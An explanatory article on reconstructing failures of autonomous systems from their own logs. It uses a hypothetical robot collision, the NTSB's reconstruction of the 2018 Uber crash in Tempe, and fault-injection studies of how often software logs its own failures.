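# Reconstructing failures of autonomous systems from their own logs

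## What a module log records and how an investigator uses it

Autonomous systems, such as driverless cars, delivery robots, drones and software agents, act for long stretches without a person directing each step. Engineers usually build them from *modules*, parts that each have their own task, such as perception (working out what is nearby), planning (choosing what to do) or braking. Most modules write a *module log*, a time-ordered record of their inputs, conclusions, commands and faults. After a failure, investigators read these logs to work out why it happened. They produce a *reconstruction*, an account of the events that led to the failure, tested against all the available evidence.

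A *self-report* is any statement about a module's state or actions that the module itself produces. Module logs consist largely of self-reports, which is a problem because the part that broke may also have written the record. A *faulty module* departs from its design through error or damage, without anyone intending it. A *compromised module* is one whose behaviour or records are influenced by an attacker, or by an agent acting against its operator. In both cases the investigator needs an *independent record*, which is evidence of the module's behaviour that does not pass through that module.

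Much of the method comes from computer security. *A Survey on Forensic Event Reconstruction Systems* (Dabir, Abdou and Matrawy, 2016) describes tools that start from a symptom of a break-in, such as an unexplained file, and trace back through detailed activity logs to the events that could have produced it. With a robot the symptom is physical, but an investigator also works backwards from it.

### A robot hits a bollard

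Suppose that a delivery robot drives along a dry pavement at 1.5 metres per second, about walking pace, and runs into a steel bollard. Its three modules leave these twelve lines:

```
13:58:04.00  braking     self-test: passed
14:07:30.80  perception  path clear to 6.5 m
14:07:31.20  perception  object 41 at 6.0 m, class post, confidence 0.58
14:07:31.25  planning    object 41 on path, prepare to slow
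14:07:31.60  perception  object 41 at 5.4 m, class shadow, confidence 0.63
14:07:31.65  planning    object 41 dropped from obstacles, hold 1.5 m/s
14:07:33.60  perception  object 41 at 2.4 m, class post, confidence 0.94
14:07:33.65  planning    object 41 on path, command: full stop
14:07:33.70  braking     command received: full stop
14:07:33.75  braking     full brake applied
14:07:34.75  braking     stop complete
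14:07:35.20  planning    bumper contact
```

The outside evidence includes a shop's security video of the collision, a dent in the bumper, and a passer-by's memory of the robot slowing down just before it hit. From the video, an investigator can establish that the robot struck the bollard at a steady speed and that nobody pushed it. The dent gives the point of impact and a rough check on the speed. None of this shows whether the robot missed the bollard, detected it and dismissed it, or detected it and failed to stop. Each of these defects needs a different repair, and an investigator can tell them apart only from the modules' records. Here, the perception module detected the bollard, reclassified it as a shadow, then detected it again when the robot was 2.4 metres away.

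Kacianka, Kelbert and Pretschner (2016), in *Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures*, illustrate the same division with a cleaning robot left alone in a room with a vase. The owner returns to find the vase broken. A camera might have shown what broke it, but someone could tamper with the footage, and it might not register a light earthquake. The robot's own log records bumper hits. Hits on walls come about 30 seconds apart when the robot crosses the room and 5 seconds apart when it turns, so a hit after 15 seconds suggests that the robot struck something unexpected, probably the vase. It could also have struck a cat, which then jumped into the vase in fright. A log of the robot's position every five seconds might have shown which happened, but the log's designers had not thought position was relevant.

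### From a recording to a ranked list of causes

Industrial investigations follow a fairly regular procedure, which Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026) describe for Volvo's driverless mining trucks in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*. An investigation starts from a short written ticket and several gigabytes of recording. The time on the ticket can be several minutes late, because people often write it after the truck has stopped, but the investigator needs to locate the fault to within a few seconds. The investigator therefore begins by finding the last moment in the recording at which the system was working normally and the first at which an error appears. The investigator takes a snapshot of every subsystem at both moments and builds an *event chain* between them, which is a timeline of messages, changes of state and odd signals. The investigator proposes hypotheses about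 the cause only after this, ranking them and giving the evidence for and against each.

In that project, AI agents analyzed 12 past incidents whose repairs were known. In 10 cases, one of their top three hypotheses pointed to the right code file. Two engineers judged the explanations; one accepted a hypothesis as correct in 9 cases, the other in only 4. The event chains did better. In 8 cases both engineers found that the chain at least narrowed the search to the right area, and neither found any chain misleading. Twelve cases from a single company are thin evidence, but the result fits what one would expect, since putting events in order requires less information from a log than proving what caused them.

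One difficulty with the procedure is that no line in the robot's log reports an error. An investigator who searches it for fault messages finds none before the bumper contact, and has to check the video to see that "class shadow" was a mistake.

### Clocks and the order of events

The argument about the robot depends on the order of events. If the braking module applied the brake at 14:07:33.75, 1.45 seconds before contact at 14:07:35.20, then the brake did not work. But if the module's clock was two seconds slow, it applied the brake after the collision, and the investigator would look for what delayed the command.

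*SoK* (Heinzl and Nissl, 2026), a review of how security software reasons about time, distinguishes two meanings of a timestamp. *Event time* is the time of the event according to the recording device's clock. *Observation time* is when the record reaches the system that collects it. Records may arrive later than the events they describe and in a different order. Clocks also disagree. One may be wrong by a fixed amount (offset), or it may run fast or slow, so that its error grows (drift). A clock that runs fast by 20 parts in a million gains about 1.7 seconds a day.

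If clock A is never wrong by more than δ_A, and clock B by more than δ_B, then timestamps alone prove that event A came before event B only when

t_B − t_A > δ_A + δ_B.

For the robot, the gap between brake and contact is 1.45 seconds. The order of the two events is certain if each module's clock is accurate to within half a second, because the errors then add up to at most 1.0 second. With clocks accurate only to within one second, the errors could total 2.0 seconds, which is more than the gap, so the order would be uncertain. Errors of this size are common. Heinzl and Nissl cite a 2007 study of about 8,000 web servers in which only about 74% were within ten seconds of a reference clock.

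An investigator has other ways to establish the order of events. The braking module cannot receive a command before the planning module sends it, whatever their clocks show. A fixed clock offset does not change the order of events within one module's log. An event that appears in two records, such as the moment of contact in both the video and the planning module's log, lets the investigator align their clocks.

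### Four ways a record can mislead

The perception log accurately records that the module classified the bollard as a shadow, but the classification was wrong. Seegers and colleagues report a more dangerous case from a rollover test. A truck stood tilted on a ramp with its dump body raised, and a roll-angle check stopped the mission. After a remote restart, the truck finished dumping at the same tilt. The restart had created a new roll-angle check that reports a safe angle until a short timer runs out, and the dump ended before then.

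Words like "success" in a log also need suspicion, because the module's designers decided what they mean. In *DeepInsight II*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran 20 simulated episodes in which a robot had to find a person, greet them and present a vehicle. Ten failed at a handoff from one module to the next, and in six of the ten both modules reported success. In one of these handoffs, navigation counted as finished once the robot reached the right spot, but the greeting also required it to face the person. The same thing happened once on a physical robot. Li and colleagues diagnosed the failures by comparing each state a module declared with a state reconstructed independently from geometry, controller events and video.

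A log can give a false record of what a module did. The braking module logged "full brake applied" and then "stop complete", but the robot hit a bollard. The other modules' logs show that it covered its last 2.4 metres in 1.6 seconds, which is 1.5 metres per second, so it never slowed. If a working brake stops this robot within a second, over about 0.75 metres, the robot would have stopped well over a metre short of the bollard, even after the perception module's mistake. The braking module probably writes "applied" when it sends current to the brake and "stop complete" when a one-second timer ends.

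Such bugs exist in real robots. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (2025) examines faults between the parts of programs built on a common robotics framework. It includes eight bugs that made the robot's action differ from the user's command, so a logged command is weak evidence that the robot carried it out. One principle that Dabir and colleagues pass on is to log the effects of actions as well as the actions, which for this robot would mean logging wheel speed alongside brake commands. They add that following all such principles at once would require an impractical amount of data.

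**A missing record.** The perception module writes a line every 0.4 seconds, but four lines are missing between 31.60 and 33.60, and the robot travelled three metres in that time. The module may have crashed and restarted, the processor may have been overloaded, or someone may have deleted the lines. The gap looks the same in each case. Heinzl and Nissl point out that even trustworthy recorders lose entries when they run out of capacity. Sometimes the system produced nothing to record. In another of the Volvo cases, a truck briefly exceeded a speed threshold, which switched off its search for undrivable ground, and the edge of a ramp disappeared from its picture of the terrain.

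A log can be altered after it is written. The robot's log opens with "self-test: passed". Suppose the robot sent a copy of that line to the operator's server at 14:00, and the copy reads "self-test: low clamping force". Someone changed the line on the robot after the crash, and without the copy nobody would know. Dabir and colleagues warn that an attacker who controls the core of a computer's operating system can rewrite the logs stored on that machine and stop it from collecting useful ones afterwards. Checking the times for contradictions is not enough because, as Heinzl and Nissl note, a forged sequence of times can be consistent. Of 38 papers on intrusion detectors whose assumptions they audited, 28 either trusted the recorded evidence or left its manipulation out of scope. None stated which of its conclusions would still hold if records were deleted, delayed or forged. A *tamper-evident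 log* makes later changes detectable, though not necessarily impossible, for instance with a hash chain, which ties each entry mathematically to the one before.

Kacianka and colleagues ask that records be sound (what they contain really happened), complete, and tamper-proof. A sound record would not contain braking's false lines, a complete one would not have the gap, and a tamper-proof one would have prevented the change to the self-test. The shadow entry meets all three requirements because perception really did reach that conclusion, even though it was wrong. Better record-keeping cannot remove this kind of error, and an investigator needs evidence from outside the module to find it.

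The log lines also don't show whether someone caused the failure deliberately. A braking module with a worn brake and a naive timer is faulty. If an attacker had installed software that ignores stop commands and writes "full brake applied" anyway, the module would be compromised, but the log would be identical.

### Self-forensics

*The Role of Self-Forensics in Vehicle Crash Investigations and Event Reconstruction* (Mokhov, 2009) is an early explicit proposal to design machines for this kind of inquiry. When a car is badly damaged, investigators have only external evidence, such as its final state and eyewitness accounts, and may draw the wrong conclusion about an internal cause. Mokhov proposed units that would monitor a vehicle's subsystems and record their observations in a formal language, so that software could test theories of the crash. He compared the units to aircraft black boxes,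 and later proposals for an "ethical black box" in robots make the same comparison.

The language, Forensic Lucid, came out of his work on computer crime and builds on earlier formal methods by Gladyshev. Its basic unit is the observation:

o = (P, t, min, max, w)

P is the observed property, which can be a measurement, a state or an event. The timestamp t is optional. The next symbol, min, is the shortest time the observation can have lasted. The name max is misleading, because it is the most time that can be added to min, so the true duration lies between min and min + max. The weight w expresses how credible the observation is.

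Observations in time order form an observation sequence, os = {o₁, …, oₙ}, which Mokhov calls a story. The witness behind it may be a person or a sensor. All the stories together, in no particular order, make up the evidential statement, es = {os₁, …, osₘ}. One observation from each of four stories about the robot might look like this, with times in seconds after 14:07 and weights chosen by the investigator:

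| Story | P | t | min | max | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | full stop commanded | 33.65 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Braking | robot stationary | 34.75 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Shop camera | robot moving at steady speed | 33.60 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Passer-by | robot slowing down | none | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 |

The passer-by cannot give a time, and thinks the slowing lasted somewhere between half a second and two seconds.

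Engineers must also supply a transition function, ψ, which encodes how the machine can pass from one state to the next. For the robot, it would include the rule that a working brake stops it within a second. Running the function in reverse, from the robot resting against the bollard back to the robot driving normally, yields *backtraces*, the possible sequences of events between those two states. The investigator writes each theory as an observation sequence too, and the software checks whether any backtrace fits both the theory and the evidence.

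Suppose braking worked as its log indicates. No backtrace fits this theory, because no path leads from a stationary robot to a collision. According to Mokhov, such a result may mean that the component is the cause, that a witness is lying, or that the component's specification is wrong. It may also mean that the investigator needs more evidence. These are useful possibilities to investigate, but the result doesn't establish which is correct.

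The weights matter when more than one theory remains. Suppose one theory is that the brake gripped weakly and the robot slowed, and another is that the brake never gripped. Planning's record (weight 0.9) supports both. The passer-by's account (0.3) supports the first, for a total of 1.2, and the camera's record (0.9) supports the second, for a total of 1.8. Mokhov prefers the theory with the higher cumulative weight, or the "longer" one, which includes more events and observations, so the second theory is preferred here. If the investigator had trusted the passer-by as much as the camera, the two theories would have tied.

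The result then depends on who sets the weights. Mokhov (2013), in *Intensional Cyberforensics*, the doctoral thesis that develops the language in full, concedes that the weights are only as reliable as the investigators or tool-builders who assign them, and that it is hard to choose sensibly between 93% and 97%. The thesis keeps conflicting stories separate instead of merging them. It scores each story by the average of its weights and treats a score of one half as credible enough. If the passer-by also reports a loud bang and a dry pavement, both at 0.9, averaging raises the story's score to 0.7, above the threshold, although the one disputed observation is as doubtful as before. It would also be circular for an investigator to give braking a low weight because it disagrees with the camera, and then count that low weight as a further reason to believe the camera.

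Mokhov acknowledges that the recorders make a vehicle more expensive to build and maintain, that they need long-term storage and processor time, and that continuous logging adds overhead. In a companion paper on aircraft, *Towards Improving Validation, Verification, Crash Investigations, and Event Reconstruction of Flight-Critical Systems* (2009), Mokhov estimates that copying the forensic data into the ordinary data stream would more than double the bandwidth and storage, and allows for duplicate recorders "in case themselves also fail". In the vehicle paper, Mokhov also worries that a manufacturer might suppress records that incriminate it, and asks that the manufacturers or an outside certifying agency make sure the units work as intended.

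Most of the scheme was still only a proposal in 2009. Mokhov had not finished the compiler or the run-time system, and he had not encoded any large realistic case. He also left open what it would cost to fit recorders to existing cars, when the data should expire and who should control it. By 2013 he had specified the language in full and written programs that convert network records into it, but the run-time system was still unfinished. The main worked cases in the thesis concern a disputed printer, a blackmail letter and a forged network address, and none involves a vehicle.

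## How the 2018 Tempe crash was reconstructed from the car's own records

The problem Mokhov described arose in a real crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, where external evidence alone could have led investigators to the wrong internal cause. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own experimental driving system. The operator, an Uber employee in the driver's seat, was responsible for watching the road and taking over if the system failed.

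The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates transport accidents. Its explanation of what went wrong inside the driving system is based on the system's own data.

### The video and the wreckage

Police released video from the car three days after the crash. *Video of Fatal Self-Driving Car Accident Shows Pedestrian's Final Moments* (Kopytoff, 2018) reported that it appeared to show the car hitting Herzberg without swerving or slowing down. She comes into view only about two seconds before the impact, starting with her shoes. Darkness should not have hidden her from the car's lidar, which measures distance with laser light, though a viewer might conclude from the video that the car's sensors had also picked her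 up too late. IEEE Spectrum's *Video of Uber Self-Driving Car's Fatal Crash Raises More Questions* discussed three ways the lidar might have failed, but warned that any conclusion was speculative without more data.

Both bicycle tyres had left marks on the bumper, which fits the video in showing that the car hit the bicycle side-on. NTSB investigators found no earlier defect in the brakes, lights, suspension or electrical systems, so they could rule out a mechanical failure. But the damage and the video could not show whether the lidar had missed the pedestrian or the software had disregarded a timely detection, because both would have looked the same.

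### The timeline in the driving system's data

The data showed that the system had detected her early enough to respond. Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away, and its lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later. In the table, "other" is the system's label for an object it could not identify, and the "left lane" is the lane next to the car's own, for traffic going straight.

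| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path | System or operator action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None | First detection |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Stationary | Treats her as a new object |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | |
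| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path | Plans to steer around her to the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Recognises an emergency; withholds braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Sounds an alert; plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | Operator takes the steering wheel |

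The system reported no sensor fault or system failure at any point in the trip. It accurately logged what it had concluded, but the conclusions were wrong, as with the delivery robot that logged a bollard as a shadow. The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian.

The car slowed from 44.8 to 39 mph in the last four seconds. It was slowing for a right turn at the next intersection, under a plan the system had made 3.6 seconds before impact. An investigator who had only the speeds could mistake this for a weak response to the pedestrian.

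### Why each reclassification damaged the prediction

The system predicted where an object would go from its *goal* and its *tracking history*. The goal depended on the object's class. For example, the goal of a vehicle in a traffic lane would normally be to continue along that lane. The tracking history was the list of places where the system had already detected the object, which showed how it had been moving. Objects classed as "other" had no goal. The system treated them as stationary and did not consider them obstacles unless they were directly in the car's path.

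Whenever the system changed an object's class, it stopped using that object's tracking history. At 4.2 seconds before impact, it changed Herzberg's class from "other" to "vehicle" and, with no history to use, predicted that she would stay where she was. By 3.9 seconds it had built up a short history under the new class, and it predicted that the "vehicle" would drive along the left lane. It then changed her class several more times in about a second, and after each change it treated her as stationary again. The system was designed to work this way, so checking the software against its specification would not have exposed the problem.

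The NTSB's figures give a rough idea of what the discarded history contained. Herzberg had just entered the left lane 3.9 seconds before impact, and she was partly in the car's lane at 1.5 seconds. The left lane is 13.6 feet wide, so her speed across it was about

13.6 ft ÷ 2.4 s ≈ 5.7 ft/s,

or 1.7 metres per second, a brisk walk. Another 1.5 seconds at that speed would take her about 8.5 feet into the car's lane, a little to the right of its centre. The damage to the front of the car was also a little to the right of centre. A simple straight-line projection would therefore have predicted the collision while the car still had time to stop.

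The system mispredicted her path even when it had some history to use. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, it had only 0.3 and 0.1 seconds of history, and both times it predicted that she would travel along the left lane. In 0.3 seconds she would have moved about half a metre sideways, and the system evidently gave that movement less weight than the goal attached to the class it had assigned her. The system also had no goal of crossing the road between intersections, even for an object it had correctly identified as a pedestrian.

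It is less clear why the system never identified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB's account of the data cites the lack of a crosswalk as a reason, and IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* concluded that the system could recognise pedestrians only near crosswalks. But the final report also explains that the system could predict a pedestrian's path away from a crosswalk if it continuously classified the person as a pedestrian, which implies that it could recognise pedestrians there. The timeline shows which label the software gave her at each moment, but not why it chose that label.

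Uber later tested the explanation by running the recorded sensor data through a newer version of its software. This version kept the tracking history when an object's class changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing between intersections. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a supporting document for its final report, Uber reported that the new software would have classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. This supports the explanation, but Uber ran the test itself. The new version also had other changes, so the test does not show how much of the improvement came from keeping the history.

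### The last 1.2 seconds

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system took the pedestrian for a stationary object and planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds, it had detected that she was fully in the car's path, and the planned maneuver was no longer possible.

Uber had limited the system's braking to a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared and restricted how abruptly the braking could build up. If avoiding a collision required harder or more abrupt braking, the system began *action suppression*. It withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over.

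The logged speeds are consistent with such an emergency. The car was travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 metres per second) and had about 22 metres left before the point of impact. To stop in that distance, it would have needed a steady deceleration of

v² / 2d = 19.3² / (2 × 22) ≈ 8.5 m/s².

When the one second ended, the system still could not avoid the collision within its limits. Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to make an impact less severe, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. Because of a slight communication delay, the data do not show whether the slowdown began before the operator took the wheel. As with the delivery robot's brake, the log records the intended action but does not establish its effect.

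### Checking the data against other recorders

Several other devices and services had recorded parts of the trip.

| Recorder | What it established | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Forward cameras | Herzberg was on foot with a bicycle, at right angles to the car | When the driving system detected her |
| Inward camera | The operator looked down from about 6 seconds to 1 second before impact | What she was looking at |
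| Volvo's factory modules | How the car moved just before and after impact | How the driving system classified Herzberg |
| Operator's tablet | She did not touch it in the last 19 minutes | Whether she was looking at it |
| Phone streaming records | Her account was streaming a television show from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m. | Whether she was watching |

The forward video shows a person where the log lists a vehicle, which proves that the labels were wrong. Volvo's modules provide the best check on the car's logged movements, because a different company built them. They kept only 8 to 15 seconds of data, but most of it overlapped with Uber's, and the NTSB found that the two sets agreed. Investigators had only the driving system's own log for the classifications, the predicted paths and the action suppression, because no outside recorder captured them.

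The investigators had better evidence about the operator. She told the NTSB that just before the crash she had been attending to the tablet, which showed the car's route and let her report problems. The tablet's data show that she did not touch it and that it displayed nothing that needed a response. She could still have been reading it, but the inward camera shows her looking towards the bottom of the centre console, below the tablet, where she had put her phone before the trip. The phone was out of the camera's view.

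Tempe police obtained the streaming records from the content provider, which KJZZ's *Police Report Faults Back-Up Driver In Deadly Autonomous Uber Crash* (2018) identifies as Hulu. They were the only ones of these records that came from neither the car nor its makers. The stream ended within a minute or two of the crash, so a small clock error could change the conclusion about whether the show was still playing at impact, but not the finding that it had been streaming for almost all of the car's 39 minutes on public roads.

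The video made the road look much darker than it was, so police also tested visibility at the site. Four nights after the crash, at about the same hour, they drove the same car slowly towards an officer standing with a bicycle near the crash site. The officer driving could see the figure when the car was 637 feet from the point of impact. The NTSB used the conditions at the site and the positions in the driving system's data to calculate that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

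### Who extracted and interpreted the data

According to the NTSB's automation report, Uber gave investigators a summary of the relevant events and, at their request, a playback of the driving system's sensor and vehicle data. The investigators then built the timeline from the sensor output. An NTSB investigator chaired the working group, whose other two members were the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving division and a senior technical adviser from Volvo. Neither this report nor the final one describes NTSB staff decoding the raw recordings with their own tools. The investigators presumably also relied on Uber to explain what the entries meant, such as how the label "other" affected a predicted path.

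This arrangement left Uber, which had a great deal to lose, in charge of the main evidence. There are still good reasons to trust the result, because the data reflected badly on Uber and matched the data from Volvo's modules wherever the two overlapped. But a company can release damaging data and still withhold something worse, which became a concern in the later Cruise and Tesla cases. If Uber had left out some of the classifications, investigators could not have detected the omission from any other recorder in the car.

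### How the preliminary figures changed

The NTSB's *Preliminary Report* put the first detection at about 6 seconds before impact and the car's speed at 43 mph. The final report gives 5.6 seconds and 44.3 mph. It also changes the time at which the system recognised an emergency from 1.3 to 1.2 seconds before impact, and the deceleration that counted as emergency braking from 6.5 to 7 metres per second squared. The NTSB does not explain these differences, although it had warned in the preliminary report that its information would be "supplemented or corrected". They are too small to affect the explanation of the crash; at 43 mph, a car travels about two metres in a tenth of a second.

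The description of the braking system changed more. The preliminary report, citing Uber, said that emergency braking was not enabled under computer control, and added that the system was not designed to alert the operator. According to the final report, the system could brake up to its limit after the one-second suppression if this would prevent a collision. The system also sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to be useful.

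The order of the classifications also changed. The preliminary report lists an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle, whereas the final timeline begins with the radar's classification of "vehicle". The automation report contains both versions, with "vehicle" first in its table and "other" first in its text.

### What investigators had to learn elsewhere

The log shows that the system withheld braking for one second, but not why Uber had designed it to do so. Uber told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms, which could have made the car brake or swerve violently for no reason.

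Volvo's own automatic emergency braking might have helped, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies said this was because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and could misinterpret each other's signals, and because the brake module had no way to choose between competing commands. After the crash, Uber addressed both problems by changing its radar frequency and working with Volvo on a system of priorities.

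Volvo's braking system was off during the crash and recorded nothing, so investigators needed other evidence of what it would have done. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product, and it assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. However, the British organisation Thatcham Research recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and found that a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

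The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* describes Uber's safety practices, based on interviews, training files, company policies, visits to the Tempe and Pittsburgh sites, and two reviews after the crash, one by Uber and one by an outside consultancy. At the time of the crash, the self-driving division had no separate operational safety department, no safety manager and no formal safety plan. It prohibited operators from using hand-held phones while driving, and posters near the drivers' lounge in Tempe repeated this rule. The previous autumn, the division had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one.

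The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. The driving system's log shows why the car didn't respond to Herzberg, but it contains little evidence about the operator's attention or Uber's safety practices.

Uber could already check whether its operators were using their phones, because the inward cameras recorded them at work. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it reviewed some of this footage and identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. It retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. But Uber told the NTSB that it made such checks infrequently, usually after someone had reported a possible violation, and it could not document how often. Investigators found no evidence that the company had reviewed any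 footage of this operator before the crash.

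## Experiments on how often a failing component logs its own failure

The driving system in the Tempe crash recorded its wrong conclusions in detail but reported no fault. One crash cannot show how common this is, and neither can a larger collection of crashes, because investigators may never learn of a failure that left no trace. To measure the rate, researchers need to know independently of the log that a component failed.

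Researchers use *fault injection* to measure how often a failing component logs its own failure. They plant a known error in working software, run it, watch from outside whether it fails, and check its log for any sign of the failure. Pecchia (2010), in *Assessing and Improving the Effectiveness of Logs*, proposed using this method to test how well logs record the effects of software bugs. His doctoral thesis at the University of Naples, *On the Use of Event Logs for the Analysis of System Failures* (2011), gives detailed results.

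### Planting bugs in three programs

Pecchia tested the Apache web server, the MySQL database and OpenDDS, which passes messages between the parts of a distributed system. None of these drives a vehicle, but the modules of many current robots communicate using DDS, the messaging standard that OpenDDS follows.

The planted errors were 13 kinds of common programming mistake, such as leaving out a function call or assigning the wrong value to a variable. These kinds came from an earlier study of 668 real bugs in 12 systems. Each run contained one planted error. A separate control program gave the software work to do and, without consulting the log, classified the outcome as a crash, a hang (no output within the normal response time), a wrong output or no failure. A failure counted as logged if the log contained even one line that did not appear in fault-free runs.

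| Program | Errors planted | Failures | All failures logged | Crashes logged | Hangs logged | Wrong outputs logged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache | 8,200 | 1,101 | 34% | 35% | 11% | 39% |
| OpenDDS, sender's log | 4,123 | 1,023 | 34% | 27% | 37% | 39% |
| OpenDDS, receiver's log | same runs | same runs | 29% | 41% | 23% | 20% |
| MySQL | 43,139 | 15,102 | 36% | 98% | 6% | 16% |

About two-thirds of the failures left nothing in the log. The two OpenDDS logs did better together, covering 48% of failures, because each contained some that the other missed. (The MySQL percentages here come from the thesis's counts; its text gives 19% for wrong outputs.)

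Even these figures overstate how useful the logs were, because a log could record a failure without explaining it. When an Apache process crashed, the log typically contained only a suggestion to look at a memory dump. Around 40% of the apparent failure notices were false alarms from runs in which the software worked correctly.

An investigator can use such rates to decide how much a clean log is worth. Suppose there is an even chance that a module hung, and that a healthy module never logs an error. If the module logs only 6% of its hangs, as MySQL did, then finding no error lowers the chance of a hang only to

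0.94 / (0.94 + 1) ≈ 48%.

MySQL logged 98% of crashes, so the same clean log would lower the chance of a crash from 50% to about 2%. The overall figure of 36% would mislead an investigator in both cases.

The rates measured in one program also do not apply to others. Pecchia and Russo (2012), in *Detection of Software Failures through Event Logs*, analyzed 17,387 experiments on three systems and found that the kind of bug made no difference to whether the log recorded the failure. But the systems differed greatly in how often they logged the same type of failure. Pecchia and Russo attribute these differences to the systems' architecture, the placement of the logging instructions and the support from the surrounding software.

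### Why the line is missing

Pecchia looked for the cause in the source code of eight software projects, about 3.5 million lines in all. In 73% of cases, the instruction to write a log line sat behind an "if". The program does a block of work, tests whether something went wrong, and writes a line if the test detects an error. Let R mean that execution reaches the test, and I that the test recognises the error. The log misses the error when

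not R, or (R and not I).

A component that crashes or enters an endless loop never reaches the test, so R is false. If a component computes a wrong value instead, it usually does reach the test, but the value passes and the program continues. This happened when the delivery robot's perception module classified the bollard as a shadow. The module reported no error because none of its tests could detect the mistake.

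MySQL logs a high proportion of its crashes because a second, very small process starts the database and collects its error messages, and the operating system notifies this process when the database crashes. Apache also has a parent process, but it does other work too, and Pecchia suspects that the parent's own failures go unnoticed. In OpenDDS, the receiver's log recorded some crashes at the sender. In each of these cases, the useful log entry is an independent record written by a process that was still running.

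### Recording the start and the end

Pecchia proposed *rule-based logging*, in which each component sends a short message to a separate monitor when it starts a service and another just before it finishes normally. It also sends a message before and after each call to another component (an *interaction*). If it leaves a service through an error exit, it sends a "complaint", and it sends a regular heartbeat to show that it is still running. The monitor logs an error if an expected message does not arrive.

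The monitor learns how long to wait from experience. After each normal run of a service, it updates the expected duration D using the latest duration d:

new D = 0.8 × old D + 0.2 × d.

In the experiments, it reported an error after three times the expected duration.

Suppose that the delivery robot's braking module hangs while waiting for the brake's motor controller to reply. The monitor expected a stop to take 1.00 second, and the last one took 1.10, so D is now 1.02 seconds and the limit is 3.06. The controller normally replies within 0.10 seconds, which gives a limit of 0.30. The module sends the first two messages below, and the monitor writes the other two lines:

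```
14:07:33.70  braking  service start: stop
14:07:33.72  braking  interaction start: brake controller
14:07:34.02  monitor  interaction error: brake controller
14:07:36.76  monitor  service error: stop
```

The order of the errors points to the controller, whereas an ordinary log might have ended at "command received: full stop" and left the investigator to guess what happened next. The second error came 1.56 seconds after the robot hit the bollard, which is too late to prevent the collision but still useful for a reconstruction if the monitor survives.

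In the original version of the accident, however, the braking module probably wrote "stop complete" when a timer ended. It would have sent the monitor a normal end message on time, so the monitor would have found nothing wrong.

Rule-based logging recorded 94% of the failures in Apache and 89% of those in OpenDDS. The share of Apache's hangs that were logged rose from 11% to 98%, and false alarms fell to about 8% across the two programs. Pecchia tested his own method on the same planted errors that had exposed the old method's weakness. However, he planted errors throughout the code and added the new logging instructions to only part of it, about 20 of 80 source files in OpenDDS. The journal paper *Event Logs for the Analysis of Software Failures* (Cinque, Cotroneo and Pecchia, 2013) presented the approach with about 12,500 experiments.

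The results for wrong outputs need more caution because "wrong output" included every failure other than a crash or hang. The new log covered 88% of these failures in Apache and 83% in OpenDDS, which seems too high for a method that mainly checks for missing messages. In more than half of the Apache cases that the ordinary log missed, however, the server stopped during startup, and complaints logged at error exits can record that kind of failure. If a component returns a wrong value through its normal exit, only a check written for that particular application is likely to detect it.

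Pecchia also ran both kinds of log for 32 days on a prototype that processed flight plans for air traffic control, and triggered 2,502 crashes and hangs. The ordinary log recorded 1,289 failures, all of them crashes, so an engineer relying on it would have put the average time between a restart and the next failure at 34 minutes instead of 17. The rule-based log recorded all 2,502. The test favoured the rule-based log because the triggered failures included no wrong values.

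The extra instructions had little effect on Apache at up to 500 requests per second. They slowed it more as it approached its limit of about 5,000, though its response times remained acceptable for a web server. OpenDDS showed no significant slowdown at up to 1,000 messages per second. Most of the overhead comes from the messages to the monitor. In the air traffic test, the components sent about 30 million of these messages to produce a log of 4,500 lines.

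### From servers to robots

These experiments are more than a decade old and cover only software errors. In *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, Thierauf and Scheutz classified failures from about 450 dives of Sentry, an underwater research robot, and found that mechanical and electrical failures were the most common. A flooded sensor, for example, may stop reporting without logging an error. They worked from the operators' written accounts of each dive, so their results do not show how many of the failures Sentry itself logged.

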